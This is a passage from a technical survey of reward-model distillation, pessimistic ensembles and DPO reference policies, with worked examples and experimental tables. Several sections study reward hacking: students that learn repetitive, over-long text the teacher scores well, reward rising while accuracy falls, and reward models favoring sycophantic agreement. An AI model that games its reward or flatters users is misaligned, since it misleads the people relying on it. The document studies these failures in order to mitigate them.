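A larger teacher usually helped by only a few points, and on SuperGPQA the larger Qwen teacher was worse. Because the measure sums log-ratios over all tokens, length differences may explain some of the wrong preferences.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops responses on which the teacher and checker disagree, when a checker is available. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to complete the student's partial solutions correctly, then uses it to teach the student. The closest equivalent for a scalar teacher is to train the reward model on the student's own responses, as Razin and colleagues did.

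### Rewarding text the teacher would never write

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which training went badly wrong. The teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
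| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss converged smoothly and the student's probabilities shifted strongly toward the responses its teacher favored, but the reward was faulty. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by average reward per token, the top tenth were mostly wrong and unusually long and repetitive. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher of another student, the highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct.

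A likely explanation is that repetition is easy to predict. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) notes that once a text starts to loop, the teacher and student agree on the next token, so the reward is close to zero. That is a good score when most other rewards are negative. Wang and colleagues describe how averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. If 100 tokens of bad reasoning have a total reward of −50, their average is −0.5, but adding 900 tokens of filler with zero reward raises the average to −0.05. A reward model that gives one score to the whole response avoids this averaging problem, though it may favor length for other reasons.

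Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher and excluded responses that reached the length limit from the loss. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the responses remained in the loss. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned student, which rarely wrote such responses, gave 16.4%, but that student was already stronger.

The ranking test works just as well for a scalar reward model. Before training, a developer can use the reward model to score a sample of the reference policy's responses, then read the highest-scoring ones. The test finds only faults that the reference policy already shows, so the developer needs to repeat it on the student's responses during training.

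## Biased preference data and training against several reward models

A developer who suspects that a reward model is biased, but doesn't know in which direction, can train several different reward models and accept only the improvements that all of their scores support. The idea comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, where pessimism means choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across all explanations consistent with the data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that a pessimistic method overestimates less often but underestimates more.

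### The least favorable teacher

Fisch and colleagues apply pessimism to a set $S$ of plausible reward models. They look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms give the policy's gain, which is its average score minus the reference policy's under the same teacher. Using the gain instead of the raw score matters because each teacher's scale has its own zero point. With raw scores, a teacher that scored everything ten points lower than the others would always count as the least favorable.

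We can reuse the three responses A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\beta=1$. Two teachers both score A at 1 and B at 2, but the first scores C at 0 and the second scores it at 3.

| Policy | A | B | C | Gain, teacher 1 | Gain, teacher 2 | Worst gain minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled from teacher 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.43 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
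| Distilled from teacher 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.34 | 0.65 | −0.66 |
| Pessimistic optimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The pessimistic policy moves probability from A to B, where the teachers agree, and leaves the probability of C unchanged. If the first teacher is right, the average true reward is 1.30, which is less than the 1.53 from trusting the right teacher but far better than the 0.76 from trusting the wrong one.

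The result depends heavily on the choice of $S$. A small set may contain no good approximation to people's preferences. In a very large set, almost any change will score badly with at least one teacher, so the best policy hardly differs from the reference. Fisch and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest set that includes a reasonable teacher, though such a set is hard to build.

### From the worst case to a training loss

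The pessimistic objective has a maximum outside and a minimum inside. Fisch and colleagues swap the two, so that the policy is optimized separately for each teacher and the minimum is taken afterward. For a given teacher $r$, the best policy is the familiar $\pi_r=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ into the gain gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r),$$

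because the $\log Z$ terms cancel. The penalty then removes the first term and leaves only $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. According to their Theorem 2, the pessimistic optimum is therefore the exactly distilled student that lies nearest to the reference policy, as measured by this second KL divergence.

A policy matches one of the teachers if its smallest distillation loss over the set is zero. Replacing this strict requirement with a penalty gives the loss that Fisch and colleagues train on:

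$$\min_{r\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

In practice they take the minimum separately for each batch, so the student can follow different teachers on different examples.

The KL divergence here has the reference policy first, the reverse of the order in the RLHF objective. It averages over the reference policy's responses and grows without limit as the student's probability of producing any one of them approaches zero. Apart from a constant, it equals the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the reference policy, which is an ordinary supervised loss and needs no samples from the student.

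### Two teachers with opposite scores

Swapping the maximum and minimum is not always valid, as a small example shows. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a prompt has two responses, each with reference probability 0.5. One teacher scores them 1 and −1, and the other scores them −1 and 1.

| Policy | Probability of first response | Gain, teacher 1 | Gain, teacher 2 | Worst gain minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
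| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled from teacher 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.76 | −1.09 |
| Distilled from teacher 2 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 0.76 | −1.09 |

Any change to the reference policy does worse under one of the teachers, so the cautious optimum is the reference policy itself. But Theorem 2 covers only policies that match one of the teachers, and the reference policy matches neither. The theorem instead selects the two distilled students, which tie for nearest to the reference policy, and both are much worse than it.

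The proof in the appendix justifies the swap on the grounds that the objective is linear in the reward. The standard result that allows such a swap also requires the set of rewards to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Fisch and colleagues define $S$ as a finite list of reward models, which isn't convex if it contains two or more different models.

Adding all weighted averages of the teachers makes the theorem hold. This doesn't change the pessimistic objective, because for a fixed policy no weighted average gives a lower gain than the worst single teacher. The optimum is then the policy that exact distillation would produce from some weighted average, with the weights chosen to keep the student as close as possible to the reference policy. With opposite teachers, the equal average scores both responses 0, and the student stays at the reference. In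 the earlier example with A, B and C, the weights are also nearly equal, and the average scores C at 1.50.

The theorem is correct as stated when a single teacher's student is nearer than the student of any average. This happens, for instance, with the wide and narrow teachers of the previous section, which rank A, B and C identically but differ tenfold in their score gaps. There, the pessimistic student follows the narrow teacher. Compressed scores can therefore determine the result even if they are inaccurate, which is a reason to put all the teachers on a common scale first.

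The practical loss has the same gap as the proof. It requires agreement with at least one teacher, which is much weaker than requiring an improvement under all of them. In the example with opposite scores, the reference policy has a distillation loss of 4 under either teacher, while matching one teacher reduces the loss to $0.43\gamma$, or 0.004 at $\gamma=0.01$. Training would therefore match one teacher, and chance differences in initialization or batch order would determine which.

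### Why one teacher can stand for many

The KL penalty also makes sense with a single teacher. Suppose training ends at a policy whose distillation loss is $\lambda$. No other policy with a loss of at most $\lambda$ can be nearer to the reference, because the sum of its loss and penalty would then be lower. Every policy with a loss of at most $\lambda$ has an implicit reward whose gaps differ from the teacher's by a mean squared error of at most $\lambda$. So the penalty has the same effect as taking all the reward functions within that distance of the teacher and distilling the one whose student stays nearest to the reference. Fisch and colleagues state this as Proposition 4.

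For example, suppose a teacher scores one of two equally likely responses 2 points above the other, with $\beta=1$. With $\gamma=4$, chosen large to make the effect visible, the student's gap is 1.40. The neighborhood consists of all teachers with gaps between 1.40 and 2.60, and the student is the same as if it had been distilled from the teacher with the smallest gap.

This neighborhood is convex, so the problem with Theorem 2 doesn't arise, but it still offers little protection against a systematic bias. If a teacher's length bias puts the true reward well outside the neighborhood, the student will match a milder version of the same bias. Fisch and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 in their experiments, and even the largest would lower the gap in this example by only 0.002. The penalty probably matters more for responses that aren't in any training pair, where the distillation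 loss has no direct effect.

Pessimistic DPO adds the same KL term to the DPO loss and needs no teacher. The corresponding set contains every reward function whose DPO loss is within some margin of the minimum. DPO alone drives the gap on a singly labeled pair to infinity (see the section on preference labels). But a very large gap lowers the loss only slightly more than a moderate one, so the set also contains reward functions with moderate gaps, and the KL term favors those. For two equally likely responses at $\beta=1$, the gap that minimizes the combined loss is $\log(1+2/\gamma)$, which is 5.3 for $\gamma=0.01$ and 3.0 for $\gamma=0.1$.

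Like IPO, pessimistic DPO gives every pair in this simple setting the same target gap, but overlapping comparisons affect it less. When Fisch and colleagues added the third comparison from the earlier IPO example, the probabilities under pessimistic DPO hardly changed. When a gap exceeds the target, the pessimistic DPO loss rises less steeply than a squared loss, so one conflicting pair distorts the others less.

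### Summaries with a length bias

To test these methods on biased preferences, Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then relabeled every pair with the oracle and treated its labels as correct. In the relabeled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. Every label agreed with the oracle, so the bias came entirely from the choice of pairs. A reward model trained on the 20% set would still learn that shorter summaries are usually better.

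| Method | Teachers | KL penalty toward the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | No |
| IPO | None | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | None | Yes |
| Distillation | One, trained on all 30,000 pairs | No |
| Pessimistic distillation | The same one | Yes |
| Ensemble distillation (e-DPO) | Five, with different length biases | Yes |

For the ensemble, Fisch and colleagues drew five smaller datasets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. The policies first learned from human-written summaries and then trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method and training set, trying values from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants. They evaluated each policy by the oracle's average score on its summaries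 of unseen posts, compared with the score before preference training.

Training improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won half the pairs or fewer, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO by statistically significant margins, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won 70% or 80% of the pairs, plain distillation from one teacher did best and again significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the teacher's scores contributed more than the penalty.

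The low range is harder because the oracle tends to prefer longer summaries, so a training set that favors short ones teaches the opposite tendency. In the high range, the bias matches the oracle's preference, and exaggerating it probably does little harm. Consistent with this, the best $\beta$ for the DPO variants was higher when longer summaries won less often, which means that they did better by staying closer to the reference policy when the data was more misleading.

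### Which teacher the student matched

During training, Fisch and colleagues recorded which of the five teachers came closest to the student's implicit reward on each example. When the training set favored short summaries, the closest teacher was often one that favored long summaries, and vice versa. They suggest that the ensemble succeeded because the student could learn from teachers that did not share the bias of its training data.

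The loss plausibly explains this pattern. At the start of training, each teacher's distillation loss is its average squared score gap, so the minimum selects the teacher with the smallest gaps. Suppose the shorter of two summaries is better by 1 point of quality, and each teacher's length bias shifts the score gap by 0.8 in one direction or the other. A teacher biased toward short summaries then gives a gap of 1.8, while one biased toward long summaries gives 0.2. In a set where the shorter summary usually wins, the teacher biased toward long summaries has much smaller gaps on most pairs, so the student begins by following it.

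If this explanation is right, the ensemble counteracts whatever bias the training set has, including a bias that the oracle shares. That would explain why it lost to a single teacher when long summaries usually won. The rule could also favor a teacher whose gaps are small because it has learned very little. Giving every teacher's scores the same spread before training would test the explanation, because it should weaken the preference for teachers with the opposite bias.

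### Dialogues without an added bias

Fisch and colleagues also ran the methods on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset of assistant dialogues, without changing the mix of pairs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble against starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| One teacher against starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
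| DPO against starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| One teacher against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The ensemble's net lead over DPO was 2.8 points, and a lead that small would need about 5,000 comparisons to be twice its standard error. Fisch and colleagues describe the gains as modest but consistent. The direct comparison with DPO supports "consistent" only for the ensemble, if at all.

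Nath and colleagues also found little difference between e-DPO and DPO in the experiments described earlier. They object that e-DPO depends on a carefully constructed ensemble, which limits its practical use.

### What the ensemble needed to know

The objection is fair for the length experiment. Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and built five teachers that differed in exactly that respect. They also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run, which requires no such knowledge, but it gave no gain. The checkpoints were trained on the same pairs, so they probably had much the same bias.

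Someone who knows about the bias could more simply balance the data and train one teacher. If the longer summary wins in 20% of 30,000 pairs, there are about 6,000 pairs where it wins, enough for a balanced set of up to 12,000. The experiment has no run with a single teacher trained on balanced data, or with the plain average of the five teachers' scores, so it can't show how much taking the minimum over teachers adds beyond the effect of more varied data.

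Balancing preference data for length weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward model less accurate overall, according to evidence reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). On prompts where people wanted a longer answer, failures more than doubled. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimization toward another, because reward models rely on several superficial features at once.

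The direction of the bias also limits what the experiment shows about ordinary preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred ones in such data. The usual worry is therefore that a policy becomes too wordy. This bias matches the training sets on which a single teacher did best. But the oracle in this experiment also scores longer summaries higher, and may reward extra length that a reader would find tedious. The ensemble's success with data that favor short answers doesn't show whether it would prevent wordiness.

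### Other ways to be pessimistic

Another cautious approach is to take the minimum for each response instead of for each teacher. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of policies in place of reward models, shifts their implicit rewards to a common zero for each prompt, and scores each response by its lowest shifted reward. The shift is necessary because the models' constants no longer cancel when different models score the responses being compared.

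The same rule would work for ordinary teachers, and its scores could be used directly in the basic distillation loss. In the example with A, B and C, the lowest scores are 1, 2 and 0, so C's probability falls to 0.05, while the objective of Fisch and colleagues leaves it at 0.20. The lowest-score rule treats a response the teachers disagree on as a bad one. This is safer if overrated responses are the main danger, but wasteful if the disputed responses are often good. With the two opposite teachers, both responses get −1 and the student correctly stays at the reference policy.

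Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model to be pessimistic before the policy trains on it. On Reddit summaries, they then dropped the KL penalty, and the policy performed well despite moving far from the data. They argue that the usual penalty rules out good policies merely because they are far from the data. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, propose pessimistic objectives for RLHF, prove that these resist overoptimization, and present two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO.

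Keeping a policy closer to its reference during offline training may amplify reward hacking when the policy later trains online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports this effect in experiments with reasoning models, contrary to the assumption that conservative offline training makes the online stage safer.

### Errors that reward models share

Every form of pessimism over an ensemble relies on disagreement among the teachers. If both teachers in the first example scored C at 3, the least favorable teacher would still overrate it, and the pessimistic policy would produce C 53% of the time.

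Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help when errors are partly shared. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

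Adding judges reduces only the second part of the error, $u$. If $c$ and $u$ each have a variance of 0.5, averaging four judges lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.625, and adding more can't lower it below 0.5. Disagreement between judges depends only on $u$, so they can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

The scores alone cannot reveal a bias that all the reward models share. If every model overrates polite responses by one point, their scores are identical to those accurate models would give if polite responses really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers.

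The shared part of the error appears to be large. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would have. If the judges had equal variances, this corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because the audit measured quality with another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks exactly like an error the whole panel shares.

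They also compared ways of combining five judges. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math test problems, and they used the combined score to select one answer per problem. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems.

| How the scores were combined | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Average | 10.0% |
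| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

Selecting by the minimum gave a correct answer for just one more problem than selecting by the average, and no rule was reliably better than the average. The average beat individual judges by a small margin. These results are only indirect evidence about training, because they come from selecting answers on one task with a generator that was rarely right. They are consistent with the theory that no combining rule can remove errors that all the judges make.

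Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and to rerank finished responses. Ensembles worked better when their members had different random seeds in pretraining than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and both kinds beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors. The useless checkpoint ensemble in the length experiment fits this pattern, since checkpoints differ even less than models fine-tuned with different seeds.

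*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the combined judgments of several language models as the reward. Combining the judgments made the reward smoother but did not prevent a late collapse, in which the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Reward models from different developers can also share a bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy, a preference for agreeing with the user, in all five of the reward models it tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set that steered the model toward a mistaken view. Public reward models with diverse architectures gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on similar shares of the prompts.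 An ensemble of such models would disagree too little about sycophantic responses for pessimism to limit sycophancy. To do for sycophancy what Fisch and colleagues did for length, a developer would have to find or select preference pairs in which the response correcting the user was preferred.

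## Weak reference policies

A reference policy is weak on a prompt if it rarely produces the responses that people would rate highest. In most preference training, a single supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is the policy's starting point, the baseline against which the implicit reward compares the policy's probabilities, and often the source of the responses that the teacher scores. A weak SFT model causes a different problem in each of these roles, and most remedies fix only one of the problems.

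### Three jobs for one model

The reference model matters as a starting point only when the fit is imperfect, which it always is in practice because the training pairs cover so few of the possible responses. The starting model then helps determine what the student does on the rest.

As a reference, the model affects the result even when the fit is perfect. Zero distillation loss means that, for any two responses to a prompt,

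$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The teacher affects the student's preference between two responses only through the gap between their scores, divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy strongly favors the worse response, the student will too, unless this term is large enough to reverse the order.

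When the reference policy supplies the responses, it determines which of the teacher's judgments the student is trained on. A teacher may score a certain kind of answer accurately, but the student can't learn to do the same from pairs that contain no such answers.

A developer can use a different model for each of the three roles. The loss needs only one log-probability per response from the reference policy, and the responses can come from any source.

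### A rare best response

We can make the reference policy in the running example weak by having it produce B only once in a thousand responses. The teacher still scores A, B and C at 1, 2 and 0. Each letter here stands for a kind of response, because any single long text has a tiny probability. B could be a correct proof, for example.

| Response | Teacher's score | Reference probability | Exact fit, β = 1 | Exact fit, β = 0.161 |
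|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.729 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.499 | 0.267 | 0.001 |

At $\beta=1$, training quadruples B's probability, but only to 0.4%. Even with a perfect teacher and a perfect fit, the average reward rises only from 0.50 to 0.74. With the original reference policy, which produced B 30% of the time, the same teacher and $\beta$ gave an average reward of 1.53.

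Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.16 gives B half the probability, but it also makes the student far more sensitive to the teacher's errors. An error of $\delta$ multiplies a response's odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so an error of 1 multiplies them by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by about 500 at $\beta=0.161$.

The next table shows the average true reward when the teacher overrates C. For a fair comparison, each $\beta$ is the value that would give B half the probability if the teacher were correct.

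| Teacher's error on C | Original reference policy, β = 1.44 | Weak reference policy, β = 0.161 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| +1 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Before training | 1.10 | 0.50 |

With an error of 2, the student with the original reference policy is still slightly better than it was before training, but the student with the weak reference policy produces C almost every time.

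A weak reference policy requires a more accurate teacher. Suppose the reference policy makes a worse response $k$ times as likely as a better one, and the true reward gap between them is $\Delta$. The distilled policy makes them equally likely when $\beta=\Delta/\log k$. At that $\beta$, an error of $\delta$ in the teacher's estimate of the gap multiplies the odds by $k^{\delta/\Delta}$. With $k=500$, an error half as large as the true gap changes the odds by a factor of about 22.

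### Pairs without a good response

If the weak model also writes the training responses, only 0.2% of pairs contain B. Sampling eight responses per prompt instead of two raises the chance of seeing B on a given prompt to just 0.8%.

The distillation loss then contains almost no information about B. If the student learns the gap between A and C exactly but makes B's implicit reward two points too low, the loss falls from 0.50 before training to 0.008, which looks like an excellent fit. At $\beta=0.161$, however, that error divides B's odds by about 250,000, so the student almost never gives B, the best answer. Held-out pairs from the same model would not reveal the problem either, because they contain B just as rarely.

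Coverage is the usual name for how well the available responses represent those of a better policy, but definitions vary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a dataset's coverage as how well its recorded pairs cover the pairs that two given policies would produce. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) discusses definitions that compare the reference policy with a policy earning high true reward, and whether quality could be measured without that comparison.

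Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze how poor coverage limits learning. Their coefficient $C$ is large when features that vary among the optimal policy's responses hardly vary among the sampled ones. In their worst case, a learner with $n$ labeled pairs from a fixed model can't bring the KL divergence between the optimal policy and its own policy much below the smaller of $C/n$ and $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. They note that if another model wrote the responses, its coverage replaces the starting model's. The bound therefore depends on the model that wrote the responses, which need not be the reference.

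DPO needs fewer pairs when it samples new responses in each round. To estimate the policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. With new responses in each round, DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the parameters can be from those of the reference policy. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is roughly 5,000 pairs instead of 100,000, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Each update moves the policy closer to the optimum, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter. But the first batch comes from the starting model, and either method needs about $C$ pairs before it learns much.

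Kim and colleagues also analyze distillation. A teacher's scores lack the randomness of preference labels, so with fresh responses the error can shrink as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. It stops shrinking when it reaches the teacher's own error on the optimal policy's responses.

If the reward is a linear function of known features, a student can recover the function exactly from noiseless scores on a fixed dataset. It could then work out B's reward from other responses that share B's features. A language model is not guaranteed to generalize from A and C to B in this way, so the coverage of its training responses still matters.

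### Choosing β and the reference model in DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied both $\beta$ and the reference model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. One was built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled to correct for the judge's preference for long answers. "Correct order" is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

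| β | Mistral score | Mistral, correct order | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2, correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

The columns for correct order show the reference policy's influence on real text. At $\beta=0.1$, the trained Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly because they still reflected the reference policy's preferences. Lowering $\beta$ reversed more of those preferences, but very small values made the text worse. The probabilities of a few tokens changed by enormous factors. The end-of-text token's probability fell the most, and responses became longer.

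Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference policy with a stronger model but still started training from the SFT model. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on the same benchmark, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over all values of $\beta$.

| Student | Reference: the student's own SFT model | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Reference: Llama 3 70B Instruct |
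|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Using the stronger Mistral model as the reference raised the Mistral student's score by four points. With the same reference, Tulu 2 scored lower than it had before training and degenerated at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the student, for example by sharing its base model. The Mistral result is the only substantial evidence for this. With Llama 3 as the reference, Tulu 2 gained 0.7 points on 804 prompts, which is too small a gain to trust, and those two models don't even share a tokenizer.

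In both successful combinations, the best $\beta$ was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was the reference. This fits the formula, since a reference policy that already favors good responses needs less reweighting. However, the Mistral student only roughly matched its new reference, a model of the same size that was already available.

All of these experiments used DPO, and an unfamiliar reference could affect regression to a teacher's scores differently. When the reference is not the starting model, the implicit rewards are no longer zero at the start. The log-probability difference between two long responses can easily vary by 50 from one model to another, which at $\beta=0.1$ is an implicit reward gap of 5. If the gap favors the preferred response, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.007, so the pair has little effect on training. A squared loss would instead train the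 student to remove any excess over the teacher's gap. Regression would therefore pull the student more strongly toward the reference's relative probabilities, which could increase both the benefit of a good reference and the harm from an incompatible one.

### An already optimized model as the reference

A developer without a suitable stronger model can train one. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. It then restarts from the original SFT model and trains on the same pairs, with the optimized model as the reference.

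Pan and colleagues see the reference in DPO as a way to weight the data. In ordinary DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whereas a reference optimized in a first training run gives pairs different weights from the first step of the second run. With $\beta=0.05$, a pair starts at 0.73 if the first run raised its log-probability gap in favor of the winner by 20, and at 0.27 if the gap fell by 20. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned.

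The table shows length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, after separate searches for the best settings.

| Student | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO model as reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

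The extra compute doesn't seem to explain the gains. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which use as much compute as Pre-DPO, scored 11.0 and 35.2 on the two Llama models, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3. Pan and colleagues also split the preference data in half and trained a reference on each half. On one half, training scored 13.9 with the reference that had seen the same pairs, 12.9 with the other reference and 11.6 with plain DPO. On the other half, all three scores were within 0.3 points of one another.

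Pre-DPO is also a test of DPO alone, and its benefit may not carry over to distillation. If both rounds were exact regressions to the same teacher, with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the optimized reference would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_1}$ and the final policy to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_1+r/\beta_2}.$$

Two rounds at 0.05 would therefore end at the same policy as a single round at 0.025. Any additional gain would have to come from an imperfect fit, for instance if the optimized reference makes some pairs easier to learn.

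### When the reference prefers the worse response

As an earlier example showed, a pair's weight in DPO can shrink to almost nothing before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. It affects pairs on which the reference favors the rejected response, and these are common. Even a reference already trained with SimPO gave the rejected response the higher probability on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

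HyPO keeps the reference's log-probability gap when the reference favors the preferred response and sets the gap to zero otherwise. The table compares HyPO with SimPO, which has no reference, and with the earlier TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Student | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
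| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

HyPO also benefited here from a SimPO-trained reference model and an extra margin in the loss. Without the better reference, its score fell from 34.7 to 29.3 on the Llama SFT model and from 49.5 to 45.3 on the Instruct model. In a simpler test with the same SFT reference for both methods, HyPO still won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO.

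In the rare-response example, the same change to the distillation loss would make B's probability about 67% instead of 0.4% at $\beta=1$, because it would in effect treat A, B and C as equally likely before training. But a response may be rare because it is bad. If the teacher overrates a rare bad response, the reference's low probability is the only protection, and HyPO's rule removes it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with labels. When a label is wrong and the reference correctly favors the other response, HyPO trains the model more strongly toward the wrong response than DPO does.

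### Fresh responses with a fixed reference

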